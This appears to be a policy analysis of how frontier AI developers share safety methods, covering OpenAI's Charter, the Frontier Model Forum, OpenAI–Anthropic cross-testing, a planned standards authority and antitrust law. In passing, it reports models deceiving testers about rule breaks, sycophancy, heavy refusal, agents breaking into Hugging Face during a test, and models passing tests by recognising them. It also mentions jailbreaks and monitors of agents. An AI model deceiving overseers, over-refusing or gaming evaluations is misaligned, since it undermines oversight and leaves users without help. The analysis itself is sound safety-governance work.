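More testing might not settle whether the trigger has been met, because the companies disagree about the future and about which work counts. Each also has a reason to favour its own answer. OpenAI would lose most of its business if it found that the trigger had been met, while Birch can attract investors by predicting AGI within two years.

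The vague wording still has some merit, because nobody knew in 2018 what the leading systems would look like, and a precise test might have become useless or easy to game. The clause also gives rivals a reason to be careful, since only careful rivals can qualify for help. But that incentive is weak if they cannot tell how OpenAI would judge them or don't believe it would keep the promise.

### Which way the help flows

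The clause sends a follower's effort to the leader, so it may lower the risk less than sharing the leader's method would. In the earlier example of five developers, the combined yearly chance of a disaster was 7.9 per cent while one company kept its method to itself. That chance falls to 6.1 per cent if one of the other four stops developing AI and joins that company, and to 1 per cent if all five adopt the method.

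This calculation leaves out the clause's main purpose, which is to give the leader time. A leader with one fewer competitor close behind could delay a release to test it properly, and could use OpenAI's researchers and computing power for safety work. But any other developers would still be competing, and the clause would not give them the leader's method.

Two other passages in the Charter come closer to a promise to share methods. OpenAI committed itself to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published over time, while sharing safety, policy and standards research became more important. These statements don't depend on a triggering event and could benefit every developer, but they don't specify how much OpenAI must share, so it could comply by publishing a finding while withholding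 the method behind it.

OpenAI has partly kept this promise by publishing its work on human feedback and anti-scheming training, though without the full anti-scheming recipe.

OpenAI made a more specific pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It planned to share the results broadly, and regarded improving the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the work.

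The team did share some of its research. In December 2023 it published a study in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. The setup was a stand-in for people supervising a system more intelligent than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. OpenAI released code so others could try similar experiments, and offered $10 million in grants for outside research.

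Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn its pledge to share results, but it had disbanded the team that was supposed to produce them. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, the same month and took some of the team's know-how with him.

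### The approach to Anthropic

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the assist clause in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way the company's structure gave it good incentives. He described it as being about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development. This is softer than the Charter's wording, because a company can help a rival with safety while still selling competing products.

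OpenAI's closest known step toward joining forces with a rival came in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, its board approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about merging the two companies, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. The article relied on one person with direct knowledge, who said the board was also trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly declined the job.

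Two years later, a deposition by Sutskever, who had been on the board, became public. He testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute adds that he attributed the failure of the talks to "practical obstacles" and said Helen Toner, another board member, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed his account.

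None of these reports connects the board's approach to Amodei with the Charter. The board had just dismissed OpenAI's chief executive and needed a new one, which is enough to explain the call. The circumstances also didn't fit the clause, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was then generally considered the most capable model. A merger would have joined the leader to a follower, with the follower's chief executive probably in charge.

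A merger would nevertheless have transferred safety methods more completely than any partial sharing arrangement, because researchers from both companies could have used the same recipes, tools and unwritten know-how. The merger would also have reduced the number of competitors, which could have led to an antitrust challenge.

The board reinstated Altman within days. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that virtually all of its employees had supported him. Employees would do much of the work the assist clause requires, and if the board ordered them to help a rival, it couldn't prevent researchers who disagreed from leaving for a different rival.

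### The Charter in the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning this subsidiary into a *public benefit corporation*, a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the proposal did not mention the Charter. The statement's signatories, a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, had campaigned against the original plan.

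In the May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers supported their case by quoting the Charter's mission, its definition of AGI and its assertion that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. They did not mention the assist clause. They argued that OpenAI could not ensure that AGI benefits everyone unless it found a way to compete with better-funded companies. That argument is consistent with the Charter as long as those companies are careless, but if a careful company is close to building AGI, the clause requires OpenAI to stop competing with it and assist it.

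The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's revised restructuring plan in return for concessions. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI stated that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware obtained a similar commitment, and Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in its attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain considers the assist clause an important part of that concession and has asked OpenAI to disclose any plans for carrying it out.

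### The argument of March 2026 and the new principles

At least one commentator argued in March 2026 that the Charter's typical trigger had been met. The companies' own statements provided some evidence for this. Anthropic had told the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, well within the two-year period. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over how to develop AI given its risks, which made the company a plausible candidate for a value-aligned project.

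But Anthropic's "powerful AI" is not the same as the Charter's AGI, and a company's prediction about its own progress does not establish a better-than-even chance. Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. If both companies were close, anyone making the argument would have to show that Anthropic was closer. OpenAI would also have to agree, since the Charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

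On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not repeat the promise to stop competing and assist a rival, but Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing its work.

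This expectation is broader than the assist clause in that several developers could collaborate, any of them could share safety methods with the others, and OpenAI would not have to fall behind first. But Altman did not say what would trigger the collaboration, and he did not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

He also argued that power over highly capable AI should be spread widely rather than held by a handful of companies. The assist clause is hard to reconcile with this aim because it would combine two of the strongest developers. The tension dates from 2018, since the Charter also includes a commitment to avoid undue concentrations of power. Sharing a safety method with many developers would conflict less with that commitment.

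Altman did not say in his post whether the new principles replaced the Charter, although he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. The Charter, including the assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. OpenAI described it there as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, while Altman had described his five as the ones that "guide our work". OpenAI had not explained why the newer list omitted the clause.

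### Whether anyone could enforce the clause

A rival would have little chance of enforcing the clause in court. OpenAI made the promise to the public, received nothing from the rival in return, and left the essential terms to later agreements. Courts seldom enforce an agreement to agree that leaves so much open. If the two companies signed a case-by-case agreement, it could bind them like any other contract, provided competition law allowed it.

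California's attorney general has a stronger position because the memorandum gives the San Francisco Superior Court jurisdiction over disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Taking the Charter offline would probably breach the agreement.

It is less clear that ignoring the assist clause would break it. OpenAI could argue that its only duty is to publish the document. The state could reply that OpenAI had also represented that it would use the Charter's principles, and that the state had relied on this in deciding not to object. Even if a court accepted the state's reading, it would have to decide whether a rival was value-aligned and whether AGI was more likely than not within two years. A judge would probably be reluctant to overrule the company on either question.

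OpenAI might also be able to change the Charter's wording, because the memorandum gives the Charter's web address without reproducing its text. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission, a change of control or a move out of California, but the list doesn't include amendments to the Charter. The attorney general could still object that OpenAI had gone back on a representation, but might not learn of the change until after it had happened.

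Not For Private Gain concludes that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that establishes the company and its directors' basic duties. The clause is not there, but the certificate does require directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, which may help. On other matters, Delaware law lets them weigh the mission against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

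The effect of that rule depends on whether a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue. OpenAI placed the clause under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety", which suggests that it does. But giving up the company's main business is plainly also a commercial decision, and the memorandum does not mention this case.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has the most practical power to honour the clause. It appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. It could therefore do much to make OpenAI stop competing, but making it help a rival would be harder. OpenAI must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research and staff, but the terms of that access must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property. This could prevent the nonprofit from passing a valuable training recipe to a competitor.

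Using this power would also be expensive for the nonprofit, which would lose much of the value of its shares if OpenAI stopped competing. Its 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it is to receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. All but one of the nonprofit's directors at that time were also directors of the company, so nearly the same people would have had to ask the company to stop competing and carry out the request. The memorandum requires that, within a year, at least one more director serve only the nonprofit.

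Delaware law also lets shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors neglect their duty to balance its public purpose against other interests. Most investors would not want to force the company out of its own market. The nonprofit owns enough shares to sue, but it could replace the directors instead. Employees and members of the public generally have no right to sue over the clause, though they can embarrass the company by pointing to it.

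### Whether other developers have made the promise

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a comparable public promise. Their safety frameworks mainly concern how each company tests and protects its own models. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if one of its models posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and might also inform other organisations. This does not commit the company to help a rival or stop competing with one. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models for safety problems, but neither agreed to stop competing as part of that work.

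In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI also said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include acknowledging the change publicly and assessing that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. If a rival overtook it, OpenAI could therefore assist the rival or relax its own safeguards, depending largely on how careful it judged the rival to be.

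## Voluntary exchange between frontier developers

Some frontier developers already help one another while continuing to compete. Most of this exchange happens through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members warn one another about dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and in 2026 they and Google began planning a body to write common safety standards.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

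Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

At first the exchange was informal. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they would need. All the members had signed the resulting agreement by March 2025.

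When a member discovers a danger, it must first decide whether the agreement covers it. The agreement covers only information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability could be a jailbreak or a way to poison training data by planting examples that corrupt a model. Information about a threat might include who is trying to break into a model or what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

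The member may then send the information to other members only, but it has no duty to do so. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief the Forum published in May, lists nine kinds of use that the agreement permits, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. A rival's warning might contain a clue to how that rival trains its models, but a recipient would break the agreement by using the clue to make its own model better at programming.

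Suppose one member finds a long role-play prompt that gets models to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and sends it to the other five. One of them finds that the prompt works on its own model, generates several thousand variations and trains the model to refuse them all. The agreement allows this because the permitted uses include making synthetic data to fix known safety gaps. The recipient has developed a safety method from risk information, but the sender did not have to explain how it had fixed its own model, which might have saved the recipient weeks.

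The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It also wants to keep sharing separate from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies a government body that something has gone wrong. The Forum argues that companies would share less if telling other members about a near miss could trigger a duty to report it. That is probably true, but the separation also means that six companies could all know about a pattern of near misses without the regulator knowing.

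The Forum has described the agreement in general terms but has not published the contract. Outsiders cannot tell which members contribute, how often, whether the Forum's staff remove details that would identify the sender, or what happens to a member that misuses what it receives.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum has given two short accounts of the agreement's first year, in the May brief and its February 2026 progress update. The table sorts what they mention into risk information and safety methods.

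| What the Forum mentions | Risk information or safety method | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Risk information | How many, how serious, and how quickly members fixed them |
| Collections of jailbreaks | Risk information that can serve as training data for a defence | Which members contributed them |
| "Enhanced safety protocols" | Possibly a safety method | What the protocols are |
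| Practice documents on how models should answer dual-use prompts | Close to a safety method | What the documents recommend, and whether members follow them |
| Datasets for testing answers to such prompts | Tests, which can help a company find a method | How well the tests predict real misuse |

A *dual-use prompt* is a question that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as how a virus spreads between hosts. Every developer has to decide how much its models should say in reply. The practice documents and the datasets are the best evidence that developers have shared more than warnings. A company that received both would know roughly how its model should behave and could measure whether it did, but it would still have to work out for itself how to train the model.

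The Forum developed these resources by building on information its members had shared, so they may be joint products rather than methods that one member invented and gave to the others. Neither account mentions one member giving another the instructions for a safety method. The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no example or measurement, and it has an obvious interest in the agreement looking successful. It could publish the number of warnings per year and the typical time to a fix without revealing anyone's secrets.

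A company that discovered its models were deceiving their overseers could probably report this as a flaw, but a training procedure that made models honest would fit none of the agreement's categories. Members can still publish such a procedure or share it privately with one another, but they would do so outside the agreement and perhaps without its legal protection.

That may change, since in both accounts the Forum says it wants to share safety tools more widely, including some too sensitive to release publicly. A closed channel has an advantage for a tool such as a filter that recognises questions about weapons, because attackers cannot study it there.

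### Copying a model through its outputs

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which an outsider violates the terms of service by collecting a model's answers on a large scale to build a competing model. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

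Sharing would help companies detect copying spread across many accounts. For example, a copier could open a thousand accounts at each of three companies and send so few questions from each account that none looked unusual. If one company linked the accounts through their payment details or the wording of their questions, it could share this information with the other two, which could then search their own records for matches.

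In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, explained to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives why this is a safety matter as well as a commercial one. He said that distillation transfers the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier then releases the student openly, anyone can use it with no safeguard to stop them.

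This is somewhat too general, since a student model trained on a teacher model's refusals would presumably learn some of them. But a developer copying the teacher can leave the refusals out of the training data, and it never obtains the monitors and account checks used with the teacher. Distillation therefore spreads a leading model's capabilities without most of the leader's safety methods, which is nearly the opposite of what proposals to share those methods are meant to achieve.

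The case also shows when rivals cooperate readily. Each member loses sales to cheap copies of its model, so it gains directly from catching the copier. It also risks very little by warning the others, because data about a copier's accounts reveals almost nothing about how anyone trains a model. Sharing a safety recipe brings no such direct gain and reveals more about how the developer trains its models.

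Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security-related information companies can share under antitrust law and export controls, which he said would be especially valuable for distillation. He also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new institutions, which he said would be faster. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he said he was not advocating specific measures. Still, the recommendation suits the Forum, which runs one of those channels. It would help developers outside the Forum less, unless the Forum carries out its plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

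### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In *cross-testing*, developers test one another's models for safety problems. Unlike warnings from rivals, this gives each company an outside check of its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in the summer of 2025 and published their results on 27 August. They wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

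Each company ran its own tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used an *API*, which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The companies also relaxed some outer safeguards that would have blocked the test prompts, to see how the models themselves behaved.

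In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions and so made few false statements, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that both companies also found sycophancy, even towards harmful ideas.

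The companies mostly exchanged information about risks. OpenAI learned that Anthropic's models avoided errors by declining to answer, a finding it could use, but the tests did not reveal how Anthropic had trained them to do so. Each company also learned something about how the other tests its models.

The exercise covered only models already in public use, so any danger it found had already reached customers. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5. The comparisons were also not entirely fair, because each company knew how to get better behaviour from its own models than from its rival's. A company testing through an API also cannot inspect a rival's training data or look inside the model to see why it failed.

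### The binding agreement that may not exist

A year later the two companies appeared close to requiring cross-testing by contract. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had negotiated a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers. Neither would keep the other's data. The terms excluded unreleased models, according to *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of the report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

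News outlets that repeated the story disagreed about how far the negotiations had progressed. Mint described them as under way. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, said that nobody had presented the pact as complete and that its details might change. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, placed the talks early in 2026. It cited a person familiar with them who said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before that summer's security incidents. Both companies declined to comment.

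A few days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment site, said that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a summary of other reporting. By December 2026 neither company appeared to have announced a signed agreement, so it seems they came close to one but probably did not sign it.

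Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The first is that a company that can send a rival's model unlimited questions could use the answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation, which explains the promise not to keep data. The second is that testers who keep this promise by deleting the model's answers cannot easily go back to them when someone disputes a result or a new version appears.

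He also points to legal liability: if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing of a danger, and the model then hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use the warning as evidence that the company knew. Musk, who had proposed at a conference on 15 September that developers test one another's models before release, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". He saw this as a strength, since it would make companies take the warnings seriously. Ehsan thinks it makes a voluntary arrangement unstable, because a company can avoid such warnings by staying out. His point carries less weight if the company's own testers have already found the fault, since their reports would also be evidence. It matters most for the faults that cross-testing is meant to find, which are those only a rival would notice.

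Musk's proposal would go further than the reported agreement, which covers commercial models, by having rivals test models before release. This could catch problems before they cause harm, but a company would have to show its rivals unreleased products.

Independent testers avoid part of that difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this could include source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, which a rival would not see through an API. But OpenAI has restricted whom the assessors can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the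 four seemed free to speak with employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Outside assessors could spread safety methods between companies in a way that cross-testing does not, by publishing what they learn while working with one developer. Goodfire plans to publish what it discovers while helping OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training. If it found a better way to catch such faults, every developer could read about it, though how much they learned would depend on what OpenAI allowed Goodfire to publish.

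### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most capable models before release. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

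Under his plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be offered in the American market. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update the tests every quarter at first and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

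Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026). The White House drafted an executive order to set up a body of this kind, but the order stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to Li (李), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

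Events that summer made the matter more urgent. During a security test in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI began a full review of its safety strategy, and in September the leaders of several rival companies publicly endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

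According to Li, the authority's planned work includes supporting outside tests of models before release, writing rules for how developers report incidents, and deciding how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. It would also accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as a US government centre already does. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had specified what enforcement powers it would have. This is a large omission, because FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry.

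Meta reportedly objected to new regulation and to the body the White House had considered, but its view of a purely private body is less clear. The three planners did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies had been lobbying to make sure competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI would also have to follow the government's rules. They may have done so to protect their lead, or because they took costly precautions and feared losing business to rivals that did not.

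Smaller developers worry more about who writes the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who takes part in writing them and whose interests they protect. Three market leaders drew up the plan, which gives his complaint some grounds apart from the antitrust objections.

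Cohere did join a broader pledge in November, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which suggests Gomez meant what he said about guardrails. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, agreed with six governments to develop and follow common technical standards and to give early warning of dangers. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

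As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the three companies had launched the standards authority. They could still meet their target of early 2027, but they had not yet settled its membership, its role in testing or its powers.

### How a standard could spread a method

None of the authority's reported functions involves passing safety methods from one developer to another. But a standard could still spread a method by setting a result for every developer to achieve and giving them a reason to achieve it.

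Suppose a company called Alder builds a monitor that catches 95% of the forbidden actions that testers plant in an AI agent's work. Alder tells the standards authority what the monitor achieves but keeps the code and training data to itself. The authority's experts write a secret test with their own planted actions and set the pass mark at 90%. A rival called Cedar submits a monitor that catches only 70%, so an auditor refuses to certify it. Cedar now knows that 90% is possible, and it needs the certificate to sell to banks and hospitals. After several months of work, and without receiving anything from Alder, Cedar builds a new monitor that catches 92%.

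Without a transfer, Cedar had to repeat much of Alder's work. Repeating it takes little effort for some faults, as Chen and colleagues found with their automated searches. For scheming it could take a great deal, and models might pass only because they had recognised the test.

The authority could instead prescribe the method. Hassabis wanted assessments to check that models produce output people can read. OpenAI's anti-scheming work depended on reading the models' written reasoning, so a rule requiring all developers to keep their models' reasoning legible would spread one of the conditions that made the method work. Such a rule would more certainly spread a practice than a pass mark would, but it may discourage companies from looking for something better.

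Alder would lose far less from a standard based on its monitor than from giving the monitor away, and its rivals would have to spend money to catch up. This could make Alder more willing to reveal what is achievable. It could also tempt Alder to push for a pass mark of 95 when 85 would be safe enough, because no rival could meet 95. The authority would need experts independent of Alder to judge how high the mark should be.

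### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (September 2026).

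None of the accord's reported commitments requires a company to give a competitor a safety method, or even a warning. The accord could help indirectly, since an auditor who examines a company's controls may point out weaknesses. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. The accord also includes xAI, which does not belong to the Forum, so any later exchange of safety methods could start with a wider group. The signatories would still need a new agreement on what to send and how to protect it.

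### What members gain and outsiders miss

When another company discovers a flaw, a member of the Forum can fix it in its own model before an attacker tries it there. This is valuable because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Members also get access to testing datasets that the Forum does not publish. They give up little commercially, because the agreement doesn't require them to disclose how they train their models.

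A developer outside the Forum has to find the same flaws itself or wait until somebody publishes them. Its customers and the public bear part of the resulting harm. In the earlier example of five developers, if four share and adopt the safety method but the fifth never hears of it, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the fifth company accounts for most of that risk. The members would therefore gain from helping the outsider, as long as the help did not also make its models much more capable.

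Voluntary exchange also lets a company receive warnings without sending any. Suppose six companies take part. Sending a warning loses a company one unit, in staff time and embarrassment, and gains each of the other five one unit. If all six send one warning, each gains four units overall. If one company sends nothing while the others each send a warning, it gains five units and the others gain three each. If no company sends a warning, none of them gains anything.

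Free-riding is probably manageable when companies share risk information. New jailbreaks turn up constantly at every company, so each can expect to get back roughly what it gives, and the others may notice if one never contributes. Some warnings also benefit the sender, such as those that help stop a group attacking several companies at once.

Safety breakthroughs are much harder to exchange on these terms. Suppose a new method is worth four units to each of the other five members, but sharing it costs its inventor ten units in lost sales. The group as a whole gains ten units, but the inventor would have to receive three comparable methods from the others to come out ahead. That could take years, because breakthroughs are rare and some members do far more safety research than others.

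When companies fund research jointly, none of them has to give away something it paid for alone. The Forum has taken a step in that direction. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security, a modest sum for a group that includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The Forum has not said whether a member must contribute anything to keep its access. A rule that cut off members who never contribute would discourage free riding, but it would also leave a developer that neglects safety without the warnings it most needs. The other members would have good reason not to enforce the rule, since they would share in the damage from any accident.

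## How competition law limits sharing

Competing developers that cooperate also have to obey competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's members remain cautious even with their agreement in place. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director, Meserole, testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

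### The rule in the United States

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also covers only agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to publish a method or delay a model does not break section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

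Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models. The agreement would probably be illegal even if the developers spent all the extra money on safety research.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would survive this test. But safety is a limited defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does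 not allow an agreement to be defended on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

That is awkward for frontier developers, because Askell and colleagues' case for cooperation rests largely on the claim that competition leads companies to cut safety work. A developer in court would do better to argue that sharing a method gives customers better products sooner.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can injured customers and competitors, who may recover three times their losses. A developer could therefore be sued for sharing even if federal officials approve of it.

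Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Regulators do not have to prove a formal agreement, and an exchange of information can be enough. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official stressed this in 2026 about pricing software. Article 101 also permits an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, which several leading AI developers together could easily exceed.

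### Four kinds of cooperation

*Giving a rival a safety method* carries little legal risk if the giver asks for nothing in return. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the better monitor, sends Cedar the monitor's code. Cedar's customers get a safer product, and neither company has agreed to sell less or charge more. The risk rises if Alder asks Cedar to stay out of the hospital market in return, because they would then be dividing up customers. It also rises if Alder sends a full recipe that reveals what it plans to sell next. Felstead warns that even access to an unreleased model could let a competitor infer such plans.

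*Joint safety research* is usually lawful because the partners combine skills to produce something new. It becomes legally riskier when they account for nearly all the research on a problem and promise not to work on it separately. Under federal guidelines issued in 2000, the agencies would normally leave a research venture alone if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. If only five companies could study scheming in the most capable models and three of them worked together, the two remaining companies would not meet that threshold, though the venture would not necessarily be illegal.

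*Exchanging release dates and compute plans* is much more dangerous. If Cedar knows that Alder will release nothing before June, it can keep its own prices high until then without either company promising anything. Plans for computing power reveal how large a model a rival can train and how many customers it can serve. Safety teams seldom need this information, since a warning about a jailbreak is just as useful without a launch date. Testing a rival's model before release, as Musk proposed, is harder to do safely because requesting a test reveals that a launch is near. An independent tester could keep that information from the rival.

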